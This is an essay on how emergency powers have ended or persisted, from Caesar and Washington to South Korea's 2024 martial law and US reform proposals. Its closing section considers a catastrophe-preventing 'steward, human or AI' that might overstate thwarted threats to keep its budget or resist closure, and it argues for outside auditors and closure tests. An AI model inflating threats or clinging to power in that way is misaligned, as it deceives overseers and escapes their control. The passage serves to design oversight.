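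Julius Caesar was dictator for eleven days in 49 BC, took the office again in 48, and received it for ten years in 46 and for life early in 44. According to one of his enemies, he said that Sulla had not known his ABC when he resigned. Caesar had more reason than Sulla to fear private life. Before the civil war, his opponents had threatened to prosecute him as soon as he gave up his command in Gaul, though historians dispute how serious the threat was. Devereaux thinks that many of Caesar's supporters in the Senate had hoped he would eventually resign as Sulla had. The lifelong dictatorship ended that hope, and a group of senators stabbed him to death on 15 March. Mark Antony then passed a law that abolished the dictatorship and made accepting it punishable by death.

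### Washington's commission

Americans in the eighteenth century still knew the Cincinnatus story well. Officers of the revolutionary army founded the Society of the Cincinnati in May 1783 and made their commander, George Washington, its first president.

In December 1776, with the British army threatening Philadelphia, Congress gave Washington emergency powers for six months. He could raise extra troops, take supplies from people who refused to sell them, and arrest anyone who would not accept Congress's paper money. By the end of the war, Congress could hardly have made him do anything. It could not pay its soldiers, and in June 1783 it fled to Princeton after some of them surrounded its meeting place.

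Washington's best chance to seize power came in March 1783, when unpaid officers at Newburgh, New York, discussed defying Congress and he talked them out of it. Giving up command was easier by December, because Britain had signed a peace treaty in September, most of the army had gone home, and the last British troops had left New York on 25 November. On 23 December he returned his commission to Congress in Annapolis, in front of about twenty delegates. He went back to Mount Vernon, a large estate worked by enslaved people, as the most admired man in the country. In 1789 the electors unanimously chose him as the first president, and he left that office voluntarily too, after two terms.

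### British controls that ran out slowly

Britain gave up some of its Second World War powers quickly and kept others for years. The government ended detention without trial in May 1945, within days of Germany's surrender. The main emergency law, a temporary Act passed in 1939, expired in February 1946. By then parliament had passed a new Act that kept many economic controls for another five years, because the country was short of food, fuel and dollars. In 1947 parliament let ministers use these controls for more purposes, such as increasing exports. The government also rationed bread from 1946 to 1948, which it had not done during the war.

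Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition, called the 1947 law a blank cheque for totalitarian government. After he won the election of October 1951, his own government renewed the powers every year while removing the controls imposed under them. Food rationing ended in July 1954. Parliament could have refused any of these renewals but never did. The controls ended because shortages eased and voters were tired of queuing, so ministers had little to lose by removing them. Section 215 of the Patriot Act similarly lapsed only after the NSA had stopped using it for its best-known purpose.

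### Identity cards

The National Registration Act of September 1939 gave everyone in Britain an identity card. The Act was to continue until the government formally declared the emergency over. At first the cards were for conscription, security and rationing, but 39 government bodies were using the records by 1950. People showed their cards to withdraw money from the Post Office, and police routinely asked for them.

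On 7 December 1950 a constable named Harold Muckle stopped Harry Willcock for speeding and asked for his identity card. Willcock, who managed a dry-cleaning firm in London and had stood for parliament as a Liberal, refused on principle. The magistrates convicted him but imposed no penalty for the refusal. He appealed, arguing that the emergency was over.

Seven judges, an unusually large number, heard *Willcock v Muckle* in June 1951, and Willcock lost. The war had ended six years earlier, but the judges held that this Act was still in force because the government had not made the declaration needed to end it. The Lord Chief Justice nevertheless criticised the police for using a wartime security law in this way, and said that doing so turned law-abiding people into lawbreakers.

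Churchill's new Conservative government abolished identity cards in February 1952. Doing so saved money and removed a source of friction between the police and the public, and no minister's career depended on keeping the cards. The government could legally have kept the system for years, so the pressure to end it was political. The records remained in use after the cards were abolished, because the National Health Service had adopted the registration numbers for its patients and kept using them.

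### Switzerland's vote

On 30 August 1939 the Swiss parliament gave the cabinet full powers to protect the country, as it had in 1914. The cabinet could now depart from the constitution without asking the voters. Swiss governments had already avoided referendums before the war by using a constitutional clause that let parliament declare a measure urgent, which prevented voters from challenging it. In the 1930s parliament used this clause for many economic matters, including a ban on new department stores. In January 1939 voters approved a small restriction, which from then on required a majority of all members in both chambers to declare a measure urgent.

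The Swiss parliament cut back the full powers in December 1945 but kept many wartime decrees in force. In July 1946 a conservative group from the canton of Vaud filed a popular initiative called "Return to Direct Democracy". The government and parliament opposed it, but Swiss law lets citizens who collect enough signatures put a constitutional amendment to a national vote. The vote was not held until 11 September 1949, when the amendment passed with 50.7 per cent of the vote and a majority of the cantons.

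The amendment replaced the urgency clause. Parliament could still put an urgent measure into force at once, but a measure that departed from the constitution would lapse after a year unless the voters approved it. The amendment did not itself repeal the wartime decrees, but it made governing without the voters much harder to defend, and the last of those decrees ended in the early 1950s. Cabinet members had nothing to fear personally, but they stood to lose a faster way of governing, and only the initiative gave outsiders a means of taking it away.

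One of the wartime measures still exists, a federal income tax that the cabinet introduced under its full powers. Switzerland now collects it under another name. This temporary measure has lasted because voters, who could have rejected it, have repeatedly approved it. The current authorisation expires in 2035.

### India's Emergency

On 12 June 1975 a court in Allahabad found India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, guilty of electoral malpractice. It annulled her 1971 election to parliament and barred her from elected office for six years. On 24 June the Supreme Court let her remain prime minister while she appealed. The next day she had the president proclaim an emergency on the ground of "internal disturbance".

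The Indian government arrested about 110,000 people, including most of the opposition's leaders, and censored the press. Parliament barred the courts from reviewing the emergency proclamation. In April 1976 the Supreme Court held that detainees could not challenge even an unlawful detention while the emergency lasted. In the twelve months to March 1977 officials sterilised about eight million people, many of them under threat of losing wages, housing or rations. Parliament also postponed the election due in early 1976 twice, by a year each time.

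Indira Gandhi could have stayed in office until March 1978 without facing the voters, and could probably have postponed the election again. Yet on 18 January 1977 she called an election for that March and began to release her opponents.

Historians have offered several explanations for why Indira Gandhi called an election. She may have expected to win, since prices were stable, the opposition was in disarray, and officials were telling her she was popular. Her censorship kept newspapers from printing evidence to the contrary, so it may have misled her. She may have wanted to show critics in India and abroad that she was still a democrat, as the daughter of Jawaharlal Nehru, the first prime minister. Some think she wanted to rein in her son Sanjay, who had gained great power without holding any office. Others point to Pakistan, whose prime minister had called an election less than two weeks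 earlier.

Overconfidence seems to be a necessary part of the answer, because the risks of losing were obvious. But it cannot be the whole answer, because someone who cared only about power would hardly have given up a certain year in office for an election, even a promising one. She must also have wanted the authority that only voters could give her.

Indira Gandhi's Congress party fell from 352 seats in 1971 to 154, and she lost her own seat to Raj Narain, who had brought the Allahabad case. She accepted the result, and the emergency ended on 21 March. Her outgoing government had a practical reason to end it, since the powers would otherwise have passed to people it had imprisoned. The new government arrested her in October 1977, but a magistrate released her the next day. Parliament jailed her for a week in December 1978, but by January 1980 she was prime minister again.

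Her successors made another such emergency harder to declare. The Forty-fourth Amendment, in force from 1979, replaced "internal disturbance" with "armed rebellion" as a ground for an emergency and required the cabinet's advice in writing. Parliament must approve a proclamation by a special majority within one month instead of two, and must renew it every six months. A tenth of the lower house can demand a sitting on whether to end the emergency, and a simple majority of that house can end it. The courts regained their power of review, and the government can no longer suspend the right to life and personal liberty. But governments never brought into force the amendment's stricter rules on preventive detention, a power that also applies in ordinary times.

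### Canada's nine days

Early in 2022, protesters against Covid-19 rules filled the centre of Ottawa with trucks for about three weeks, and others blocked border crossings. On 14 February Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's government declared a public order emergency, the first use of a 1988 law that had replaced the much broader War Measures Act. The government banned some gatherings and ordered banks to freeze protesters' assets.

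Under Canada's *Emergencies Act*, ministers must ask both the House of Commons and the Senate to confirm a declaration of emergency, and either chamber can end it by voting against it. South Korea's parliament used a similar power within hours of a declaration in December 2024. In Canada, the Commons confirmed the declaration on 21 February 2022 by 185 votes to 151, according to The Conversation's *Emergencies Act revoked after 10 days of police clampdowns helped end blockades* (2022). Police had already cleared protesters from central Ottawa. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau revoked the declaration on 23 February, while the Senate was still debating it. According to the radio station CJME, he said that the situation was no longer an emergency and that existing laws were now sufficient.

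It is unclear whether Trudeau revoked the declaration willingly. The trucks had gone, so he had little use for the powers. The local reporter Mayer wrote that opposition was growing in the Senate and that the declaration was at risk. A defeat would have embarrassed a minority government that had just told the country the powers were essential. The Senate withdrew the motion to confirm the declaration without a vote (Senate of Canada, 2022), so nobody knows whether it would have passed. The declaration would have expired after thirty days anyway.

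The Act also requires the government to set up an inquiry within about two months after every emergency, and the inquiry's report must reach parliament within 360 days. The Public Order Emergency Commission, led by the judge Paul Rouleau, reported in February 2023 that the government had met the Act's "very high threshold". But Rouleau did not find the facts overwhelming and said reasonable people could disagree, according to CPAC's *The Commission's Report* (2023).

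In January 2024 a Federal Court judge disagreed, ruling that no national emergency had justified using the Act. The Federal Court of Appeal unanimously upheld his ruling on 16 January 2026. According to the summary in its decision, *2026 FCA 6* (2026), the government had not shown reasonable grounds to believe that a threat to national security existed, or that ordinary laws could not deal with the protests. The measures had also violated freedom of expression and the protection against unreasonable searches. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026) notes that this is unusual because courts in the common law tradition have generally deferred to governments that declare emergencies.

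Bronskill (2026), in *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal*, reports that the court agreed on 22 October to hear the federal government's appeal. The earlier rulings came far too late to shorten the nine-day emergency, so their value lies in their effect on future cabinets. A cabinet that expects judges to examine its reasons for using emergency powers has reason to justify them better or to use ordinary law instead.

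### What made it easier to stop

All but one of these powers ended without the holder's death, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how often rulers give up emergency powers. They are more useful for comparing the circumstances the holders faced.

In most cases where emergency powers were given up, the crisis had a visible end. The British left New York in 1783, and the protesters' trucks left Ottawa in 2022. Britain after 1945 offers the best comparison because it had two kinds of emergency power at once. Detention without trial ended within days of the German surrender, while controls justified by shortages, which had no clear end, continued for years. The case of the Roman dictator Fabius shows that a firm deadline can work even when the danger remains, but Rome's political system had led everyone to expect him to step down.

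Leaders were also more willing to give up power when they could expect a safe and honoured life afterwards. Washington and the early dictators could expect one, and Sulla had secured his safety by brutal means. Caesar's enemies had given him a reason to keep power. This is a problem for anyone who wants to punish abuses, because the threat of prison makes leaving more dangerous. Canada's arrangement partly avoids the problem, since the inquiry and the courts judged the government's decision without threatening Trudeau with jail.

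Most leaders who gave up emergency powers had not created those powers themselves. A consul named the early dictators, Congress gave Washington his commission, and an earlier parliament had written the law that Trudeau used. People who had set the terms were still there to enforce them. Sulla designed his own office and resigned anyway, but his successor used the same design to stay in power.

The end of Gandhi's emergency also depended on her misjudging her public support. People writing a constitution cannot count on a ruler making that mistake, and Gandhi could make it only because she still had to hold an election eventually. India's constitution still allows parliament to postpone elections by a year at a time during a national emergency.

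## Which limits have held, and under what conditions?

Most of the rulers who gave up emergency powers had little further use for them or expected to do well without them. A limit is tested more when a ruler still wants the power. Constitutions and statutes rely on expiry dates, legislatures, courts, inquiries and elections to restrain rulers, and sometimes soldiers or officials refuse an order. Scholars disagree about how much of the restraint, if any, comes from law.

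### Expiry dates and rising majorities

An expiry date works best when someone other than the user of the power has to act to extend it, as with Trump's 150-day tariffs. In *Permanent Emergency*, McCarthy Johnson blames constitutional design for emergencies that don't end, because constitutions specify in detail how an emergency begins but far less about how it must end. Johnson prefers Germany's Basic Law, which has four kinds of emergency, each with its own conditions, and lets parliament end them. But Germany has never declared the gravest kind, a state of defence, so that part of the design is untested.

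The length of the period matters too. The Miller Center's *Emergencies, Congress, and the Executive* suggests a limit of four or five years for laws that a legislature passes in response to a crisis. Under a five-year limit, the 2001 authorisation for military force would have come up for its fifth renewal in September 2026.

Even a vote can become routine if the same majority is enough every time. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed making each renewal harder than the last. After a terrorist attack, the executive could act alone for about a week. A simple majority of the legislature could then continue the emergency for two months. The next two months would take 60 per cent, the two after that 70 per cent, and every later renewal 80 per cent. In a parliament of 200 members who all vote, the numbers would be as follows:

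| Renewal | Emergency lasts until about | Votes needed to continue | Votes that can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Month 2 | 101 | 100 |
| Second | Month 4 | 120 | 81 |
| Third | Month 6 | 140 | 61 |
| Fourth and later | Two more months each time | 160 | 41 |

Under Ackerman's proposal, just over a fifth of legislators could end the emergency after six months. The government would therefore need opposition votes to extend it, and the opposition would want to see evidence first. For this reason, Ackerman would also give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency.

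France's emergency of 2015 to 2017 gives a rough idea of how much difference Ackerman's rule would make. The National Assembly passed the second extension by 212 votes to 31, which would easily have been enough. It passed the third by 46 to 20, just under the 70 per cent required, so the emergency would have ended in May 2016 unless the government had persuaded more of its deputies to vote. After the attack in Nice that July, the Assembly passed the next extension by 489 to 26, which would have met even the 80 per cent threshold.

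The rule is also least effective when the ruling party has the largest majority. In El Salvador's Assembly, it would take 13 of the 60 members to block a renewal at the 80 per cent stage, but the opposition has only three. In a long war, on the other hand, a fifth of the members could threaten to end emergency powers the country needed unless they won an unrelated concession.

A tight limit on one emergency power may lead a government to use another. Under South Africa's constitution, parliament can extend a state of emergency once by a simple majority, but every later extension needs 60 per cent. When Covid-19 arrived, the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary law that let a minister extend it month by month. It lasted two years. That law did not allow the government to suspend constitutional rights, but it was enough for a strict lockdown.

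### South Korea's six hours of martial law

South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all members of the National Assembly demands it. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at 10.27 p.m. on 3 December 2024. The opposition had won a large majority that April and was trying to cut his budget and impeach his officials, which Yoon said was paralysing the state. The decree that followed banned all political activity, including the Assembly's.

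Yoon then tried to prevent the vote that could stop him. According to the Constitutional Court's verdict, which *Special Note* gives in English, he called the national police chief six times, and the police sealed off the Assembly. Soldiers arrived by helicopter, and some broke windows to get in. Yoon told the special forces commander to "break down the doors, go in and drag out all the people". The defence minister had a military intelligence unit try to locate 14 people for possible arrest, including the speaker and the party leaders.

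Crowds gathered at the gates, members climbed over the wall, and aides piled furniture against the doors. At about one in the morning, 190 of the 300 members, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted to end martial law, and nobody voted against. The soldiers left the building, and the cabinet lifted the order at about half past four.

The army could probably have prevented the Assembly's vote. Officers responsible for Seoul's airspace delayed the helicopters for about forty minutes because they did not know the flight's purpose. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun later testified that he had been ordered to pull members out and had told the reinforcements to wait at a bridge. The court said that the Assembly was able to vote so quickly because of citizens' resistance and the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police.

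South Korea had almost the same rule in 1980, but the result was different. The constitution then in force also let a majority of the Assembly demand an end to martial law, and the parties had agreed to meet on 20 May. On 17 May, General Chun Doo-hwan and his allies extended martial law to the whole country and arrested leading politicians, and troops closed the Assembly. The soldiers obeyed their orders, and over the next ten days the army killed at least 160 civilians in the city of Gwangju.

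So the written rule was not enough to protect the Assembly. The soldiers of 2024 had grown up in a more democratic South Korea than their predecessors. *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* (Won, 2025) notes that nobody had declared martial law since 1979, which the court attributed to democracy taking root. People could also watch the events live on their phones, so every soldier at the Assembly knew that others would find out what he did.

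Officials who refuse in secret may achieve less. In March 2004 James Comey, the acting attorney general of the United States, refused to certify part of the National Security Agency's surveillance programme. He and the director of the FBI were ready to resign, and President George W. Bush backed down. But the public knew nothing about the dispute, and the agency resumed the bulk collection of internet records four months later, after a secret court approved it.

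### Yoon's removal and trial

Removing Yoon from office took four months. His party boycotted the first impeachment vote, so only 195 members took part, and 200 were needed. A week later, on 14 December, 204 members voted to impeach him. Presidential guards stopped investigators from arresting him on 3 January 2025, but they arrested him on 15 January. On 4 April the Constitutional Court removed him by eight votes to none.

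The court ruled on whether an emergency had existed, which Schmitt thought no court could do. It found that only two impeachment trials were under way when Yoon declared martial law, and that the Assembly had not yet passed the budget he objected to. He could have used ordinary remedies, such as asking the Assembly to reconsider a bill. Yoon said he had meant martial law only as a warning, but the court held that the law does not allow it for that purpose.

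In February 2026 a criminal court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. Prosecutors asked for the death penalty again on appeal, as The Korea Times' *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law* (2026) reports. The appeal court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026).

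In a separate case, an appeal court found on 4 December 2026 that Yoon had approved drone flights into North Korea to provoke it and create conditions for martial law. The court reduced his sentence in that case from 30 years to 23, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). A rule that allows emergency powers only in real danger is therefore not enough if the person who wants the powers can also create the danger.

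Sentences like these should deter future presidents, but they also give a president whose martial law is failing more reason to fight on. A July 2025 change to the martial law statute avoids this problem. It bars soldiers and police from entering the Assembly during martial law without the speaker's permission, so an officer ordered to enter without it will know that the order is illegal.

### Indefinite detention in Britain

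After the attacks of September 2001, the British parliament let the home secretary detain foreigners without trial or time limit if he suspected them of international terrorism but could not deport them, usually because they might face torture. Most of the detainees went to Belmarsh prison in London. To detain them, the government had to set aside the right to liberty in the European Convention on Human Rights, which it could do only in a "public emergency threatening the life of the nation".

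Nine detainees took the case to the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. On 16 December 2004, in *A v Home Secretary*, it ruled for them by eight judges to one. Only Lord Hoffmann denied that there was such an emergency. The others in the majority accepted the government's view of the danger, some with doubts, but held that the measure was a poor response to it. Some British citizens posed a similar threat, yet the government could not detain them this way. A foreign suspect could also go free by leaving for any country that would take him, as two had done, which was hard to reconcile with the claim that these suspects were too dangerous to release. In July 2005, four suicide bombers, three of them British-born, attacked London's transport system.

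The ruling did not release anybody, because British judges can declare that a statute violates the Convention but cannot strike it down. Most of the men remained in detention for almost three more months. But the detention power was due to expire in March 2005 unless parliament renewed it, and the government chose not to ask for renewal. Because of this sunset clause, ministers could not ignore the judgment, which had made renewal hard to defend.

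Parliament replaced detention with control orders, which were milder. The home secretary could make a suspect wear an electronic tag, stay at home for up to 18 hours a day and meet only approved visitors. The judges had objected to the different treatment of foreigners and citizens, so the government applied the new orders to both, which extended the power to more people.

Parliament renewed control orders every year until 2011, while the courts continued to restrict them. In 2007 the Lords held that an 18-hour curfew amounted to unlawful detention, and in 2009 they held that suspects must be told enough about the case against them to answer it. The system that replaced control orders limited restrictions on a suspect to two years, but Parliament raised the limit to five in 2021. The courts made the power less harsh but did not end it, and courts elsewhere have done less. Johnson notes that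 France's highest administrative court promised the strictest review of emergency measures, but that judges often applied a weaker standard.

An official inquiry supplied some of the evidence in the Belmarsh case. The 2001 Act required a review by a committee of senior public figures, who could see secret material. In December 2003 the committee reported that nearly half of the people the authorities suspected of being international terrorists were British, and urged the government to replace the detention power quickly. The government refused, but a year later the leading judgment relied on the committee's report. Inquiries usually come too late to stop an emergency, and a government can ignore their advice. They are most useful when they give a court or parliament information that the government would otherwise control.

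### Should officials break the law openly?

The legal scholar Oren Gross argues that some emergencies call for action that no law should authorise. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), he proposes that officials who think they must break the law should do so openly and then ask the public to approve. Voters could re-elect them, prosecutors could decline to charge them, or parliament could pass an act protecting them from lawsuits. If the public disapproved, the officials would face the ordinary penalties. Gross wants to keep emergency powers from spreading into ordinary law. An official who risks prison will also think harder about whether the danger is real.

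Abraham Lincoln, one of Gross's examples, acted in roughly this way. In April 1861, with Congress out of session and rebels threatening the railway to Washington, Lincoln let the army hold people without bringing them before a judge. The chief justice ruled that only Congress could permit this, but Lincoln did not comply. He explained himself to Congress in July, and Congress did not pass a law on the subject until March 1863. But Lincoln also argued that the Constitution allowed what he had done. Officials who break the law usually make a similar claim, because admitting they broke it is so risky.

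McCardle (2022), in *Extra-Positive Legal Measures*, objects that Gross weighs the benefit to the majority against the harm to a few people, often from a minority. Those people need a final court ruling that the state wronged them, and that ruling means much less if the public can later approve the same act through an election or a new law. McCardle would let the government break a statute only if a court found the action consistent with fundamental constitutional principles. This would protect victims better, but judges would still decide after the event.

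The president began the American surveillance programme in secret, so for years the public could not approve or reject it. In 2008, the law that created Section 702 also gave legal immunity to the telephone companies that had helped. This approved the emergency practice after the event but also made it part of ordinary law, which Gross had hoped to avoid.

The legal scholar David Dyzenhaus thinks that law can govern emergencies and that Gross gives up on it too early. He draws on Kelsen's view that the state consists entirely of law, so an official who acts outside the law has no authority. In *The Constitution of Law* (2006), he argues that judges, legislators and officials can design emergency procedures that still let people challenge what the state does to them. He calls a situation in which the law gives no protection a legal "black hole". In a "grey hole", a detainee has a hearing or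 an appeal that gives little real protection. He considers this even worse because it makes the detention look lawful.

The Belmarsh case partly supports Dyzenhaus. Judges examined a security measure, and parliament replaced it with a milder one. But at first, suspects under control orders might never learn the main evidence against them at their hearings, which is close to a grey hole. The later rulings reduced this problem, but that took four years.

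### Does law restrain governments, or does politics?

In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), Posner and Vermeule doubt that legal procedures restrain a president much in a crisis. They argue that legislatures and courts act too slowly and know too little, and that presidents hold back mainly because they need public support and want to win elections. Some of the cases fit this argument, such as Britain's identity cards, which Churchill's government abolished because people disliked them, even though they were still lawful.

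However, elections protect people with votes, and emergency measures often fall on groups with few. The Belmarsh detainees, for example, were foreigners. In the United States, the army forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from their homes during the Second World War. In May 1944 the secretary of war told President Roosevelt that the army no longer needed to keep them away from the west coast. The approaching election seems to have prolonged the exclusion, since Roosevelt waited until after the November vote and the army announced the change in December. The Supreme Court also failed to protect them, upholding the exclusion the day after the announcement in *Korematsu v. United States*.

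In South Korea, law had its effect through politics, which is less than Dyzenhaus hopes for but more than Posner and Vermeule's theory suggests. Posner and Vermeule could claim the case as an example of politics constraining a president, because the crowd and the soldiers mattered more than the text of the constitution. But Assembly members knew from the text where to go, how many of them had to arrive, and what Yoon would have to do after the vote. Without a public rule like that, thousands of strangers could not have coordinated in three hours. The soldiers also had a clear sign of which order was lawful. Earlier elections mattered too, because an Assembly controlled by Yoon's party might not have voted against him.

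### Reform proposals in the United States

In November 2026, the law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin proposed stricter limits on American emergency powers, which EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026) summarises. A national emergency would end after 10 to 14 days, depending on whether Congress was in session, unless Congress passed a law to continue it. Presidents could impose economic sanctions under IEEPA only against authoritarian states, and the sanctions would need approval after 30 or 60 days. Braver and Somin would also tighten the rules on using soldiers inside the country.

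This would reverse the effect of the presidential veto. In 2019 the House voted 245 to 182 and the Senate 59 to 41 to end Trump's border emergency, but neither majority was large enough to override his veto (Manne and Weinberger, *Trust the Process*). Under the new rule, the president would have needed both houses to vote for the emergency, so opposition in either would have ended it. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to reach a final vote. Unless Congress exempted these votes from that requirement, 41 senators could end an emergency after two weeks, an even stricter limit than Ackerman's.

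Congress might approve renewals as routinely as presidents sign them. It would have 51 existing emergencies to consider, many of them sanctions programmes with wide support, and might well put them all in one bill. The rule would also not cover every emergency power. Goitein points out that the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which lets a president detain and deport people born in enemy countries during a war, does not require an emergency declaration.

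Braver and Somin therefore want courts to play a larger part. The abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026) calls for "strong, nondeferential judicial review" as well as new laws. In The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), Somin argued that judges should give "emergency" its ordinary meaning, a sudden and unexpected crisis. He also wanted a 30-day limit, which is longer than the one he now proposes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Case Against Deferring to Presidential Invocations of the Insurrection Act* (2026) reports that Braver also questions the usual view that courts should defer to a president who uses the Insurrection Act to deploy soldiers at home.

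In a post on Notice & Comment, a blog on regulation, the legal scholar Elena Chachko has suggested a more modest rule for judges. Courts should presume that a broad emergency law does not let the president do something that a specific law would normally cover. A judge could apply this rule without deciding whether an emergency exists. It would help in cases like the tariffs, where Congress had already passed specific trade laws, but not where Congress had never dealt with the subject.

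Reform has support from both left and right but has stalled. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* (2026) says that a bill requiring Congress to approve emergencies after 30 days passed committees in both houses in 2024 with only one vote against. By May 2026 nobody had reintroduced it in the new Congress. The foundation notes that presidents risk little by overreaching because a declaration takes effect at once and courts move slowly.

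In *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, Chachko and Linos defend some uses of emergency powers that reformers want to prevent. They argue that legislatures are often deadlocked and that governments will use emergencies to make lasting changes anyway, so courts need a way to tell good uses from bad ones. Under their test, a measure would need broad support across party lines and could not disproportionately burden vulnerable groups, and it would still need an expiry date. Trump's border wall and Biden's student debt plan fail this test. George W. Bush's 2008 rescue of the car industry passes because the president-elect and the leaders of both parties supported it.

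A weakness of this approach is that broad support is most common when people are most frightened. The 2001 authorisation for military force and El Salvador's state of exception both passed almost unopposed. Chachko and Linos rely on their non-discrimination test and the expiry date for such cases. The test might well rule out El Salvador's mass arrests, but it would depend on independent judges, which El Salvador no longer has. Their favourite example is also a problem, because Congress had not authorised the rescue of the car industry. If party leaders' support can replace a vote in Congress, a president has less reason to ask for one.

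### When limits held

These cases are too few and too varied to prove a general rule, but limits held more often under the following conditions:

- Another body could end the power without the holder's consent. South Korea's Assembly could do this, but the American Congress usually cannot.
- That body had information from outside the government. British judges had the committee's report, whereas the FISA court had only the government's word.
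- The people with weapons obeyed that body, or at least did not act against it. This was the main difference between Seoul in 2024 and Seoul in 1980.
- The power ended if nobody acted. The expiry date in the British detention law gave the Lords' ruling much of its force.
- The government had no other power that would do the same job, as it did in South Africa.
- The people who bore the burden could vote, or could at least bring their case to an independent court.

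## Why is an existential danger harder to declare over than a war?

Before a parliament lets an emergency power lapse, its members have to believe that the country can manage without it. After a war, they can usually see this for themselves, as Britain's could in May 1945. The danger that somebody might build a virus that kills billions has no surrender to mark its end. If no such virus appears, the authority guarding against it may be working well, or the danger may have passed years ago. With so many lives at stake, it is also hard to say that any precaution goes too far.

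### What quiet years reveal

In a simple example, people do not know which of two worlds they live in. Without protection, the chance of a catastrophe each year is 5 per cent in the dangerous world and 0.01 per cent in the safe one. At first, they think the two worlds are equally likely.

If nobody protects them and 20 years pass quietly, they learn a lot. The chance of 20 quiet years is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, in the dangerous world and 0.9999²⁰, or about 99.8 per cent, in the safe one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given evidence, puts their belief in the dangerous world at 0.358 ÷ (0.358 + 0.998), or about 26 per cent.

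If the same people had a steward, human or AI, that blocked 99 per cent of catastrophes, the yearly risk would fall to 0.05 per cent in the dangerous world and 0.0001 per cent in the safe one. Twenty years without a catastrophe would then be almost certain in both, so after 20 such years their belief that they live in the dangerous world would fall only from 50 per cent to about 49.8 per cent. They would need about 2,050 such years to learn as much as they did in 20 without the steward.

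People can also make the opposite mistake and treat the absence of harm as proof that a precaution was a waste. In the late 1990s governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing computers that stored years as two digits. Very little failed on 1 January 2000, and people still argue about whether the work was necessary. Countries that prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few failures, which is the best evidence that some of the work was unnecessary. With a worldwide steward, there would be no unprotected country to use for such a comparison.

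Some philosophers would reject even the first calculation, because nobody can observe their own extinction. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) argued that survivors would find no such disaster in their past, however common such disasters were. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) concluded that estimates based on the historical record systematically understate these risks.

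Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, answers the objection with an example. Sarah's net has six-inch holes, so she learns nothing about small fish from catching only big ones. But if she knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that there are no small fish. Similarly, the fact that people are still here is evidence that the risk has been low, even though they could not have observed anything else. Thomas has the better argument, and the objection hardly applies to Bostrom's definition of devastation, since a disaster that killed 15 per cent of humanity would leave many people alive to observe it.

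A more serious weakness of the example is that it assumes the risk is constant. If a new laboratory method appears in year 15, the quiet years before it are poor evidence about the risk afterward. A steward could truthfully point to some new invention at almost every renewal.

### Attempts that the steward stopped

Thwarted attempts would be much better evidence than quiet years. In the dangerous world, there is a 64 per cent chance that somebody makes at least one attempt in 20 years, compared with 0.2 per cent in the safe world. If the steward detected every attempt and recorded it honestly, an empty log would lower the probability that the world is dangerous to 26 per cent, the same as 20 quiet years without a steward. A single real attempt would raise it to 99.7 per cent.

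However, the steward itself reports the attempts. Suppose that, over 20 years with no attempts, there is a 30 per cent chance it would still report one, perhaps because an analyst misread a hobbyist's order or because the budget was due for renewal. A report would then raise the probability that we live in the dangerous world to only 71 per cent. The National Security Agency's claim about 54 plots shows how much such claims can shrink when outsiders examine the files.

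A log with no attempts is also ambiguous, because the steward may have made the ingredients so hard to get that nine out of ten plotters never start. In that case, 20 years without an attempt would lower the estimated probability of the dangerous world only to 47.5 per cent.

### Finding out without a disaster

One remedy is to have outside investigators with access to the raw files measure the danger. If they reduced the chance of a false report from 30 to 3 per cent, a confirmed attempt would raise the estimated probability that the world is dangerous to 95 per cent instead of 71.

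Outsiders can also test the danger directly. Each year, biologists in a secure laboratory could study how far a malicious amateur would get with goods that anyone can buy, and hospitals could rehearse their response to an invented outbreak. The results would not depend on how many plotters the steward had caught. Some results would have to stay secret, so parliament would still have to trust the testers, but it would not have to trust the steward, whose budget depends on the findings.

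Another remedy is to withdraw some of the protection and see what happens. The example shows why this is much riskier than sending an army home, since a government can usually call its soldiers back. Each row of the table starts from even odds and covers 20 years:

| Share of catastrophes blocked | Belief in the dangerous world after 20 quiet years | Chance of a catastrophe during the 20 years |
|---|---|---|
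| None | 26.4% | 32% |
| 50% | 37.6% | 20% |
| 90% | 47.5% | 4.8% |
| 99% | 49.8% | 0.5% |

Reducing protection from 99 to 90 per cent makes a catastrophe almost ten times as likely, but people still learn very little about whether the danger has passed. Only a reckless government would reduce protection far enough to learn much.

A staged withdrawal should therefore begin with the powers that add the least protection, and officials should watch for signs that appear long before a disaster. The Pathogen Office could keep reading order records but stop entering homes without a warrant, at first in one region. Outside auditors would count suspicious orders and unexplained purchases in that region and elsewhere. If the numbers stayed level for two years, the office would extend the change to other regions. If they passed a published threshold, the warrantless searches could resume. A regional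 trial would work badly for a power that is essential everywhere, because a pandemic that started in the trial region would spread beyond it.

Parliament should also state in advance what would count as the end. For example, the home searches might stop once hospitals had contained three simulated outbreaks in a row. El Salvador's government has no such test for its state of exception. If a steward cannot name any result that would lead it to recommend its own closure, legislators should treat its request as one for permanent power. New technology may make the original test obsolete, so someone other than the steward must be able to revise it, just as someone other than the user of emergency powers should decide when they end.

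### Stakes without a ceiling

The principle of proportionality says that a measure must not do excessive harm compared with the good it achieves. A judge can apply it to a curfew by weighing a week of evenings at home against the riots the curfew might prevent. This is much harder when the danger could kill everyone.

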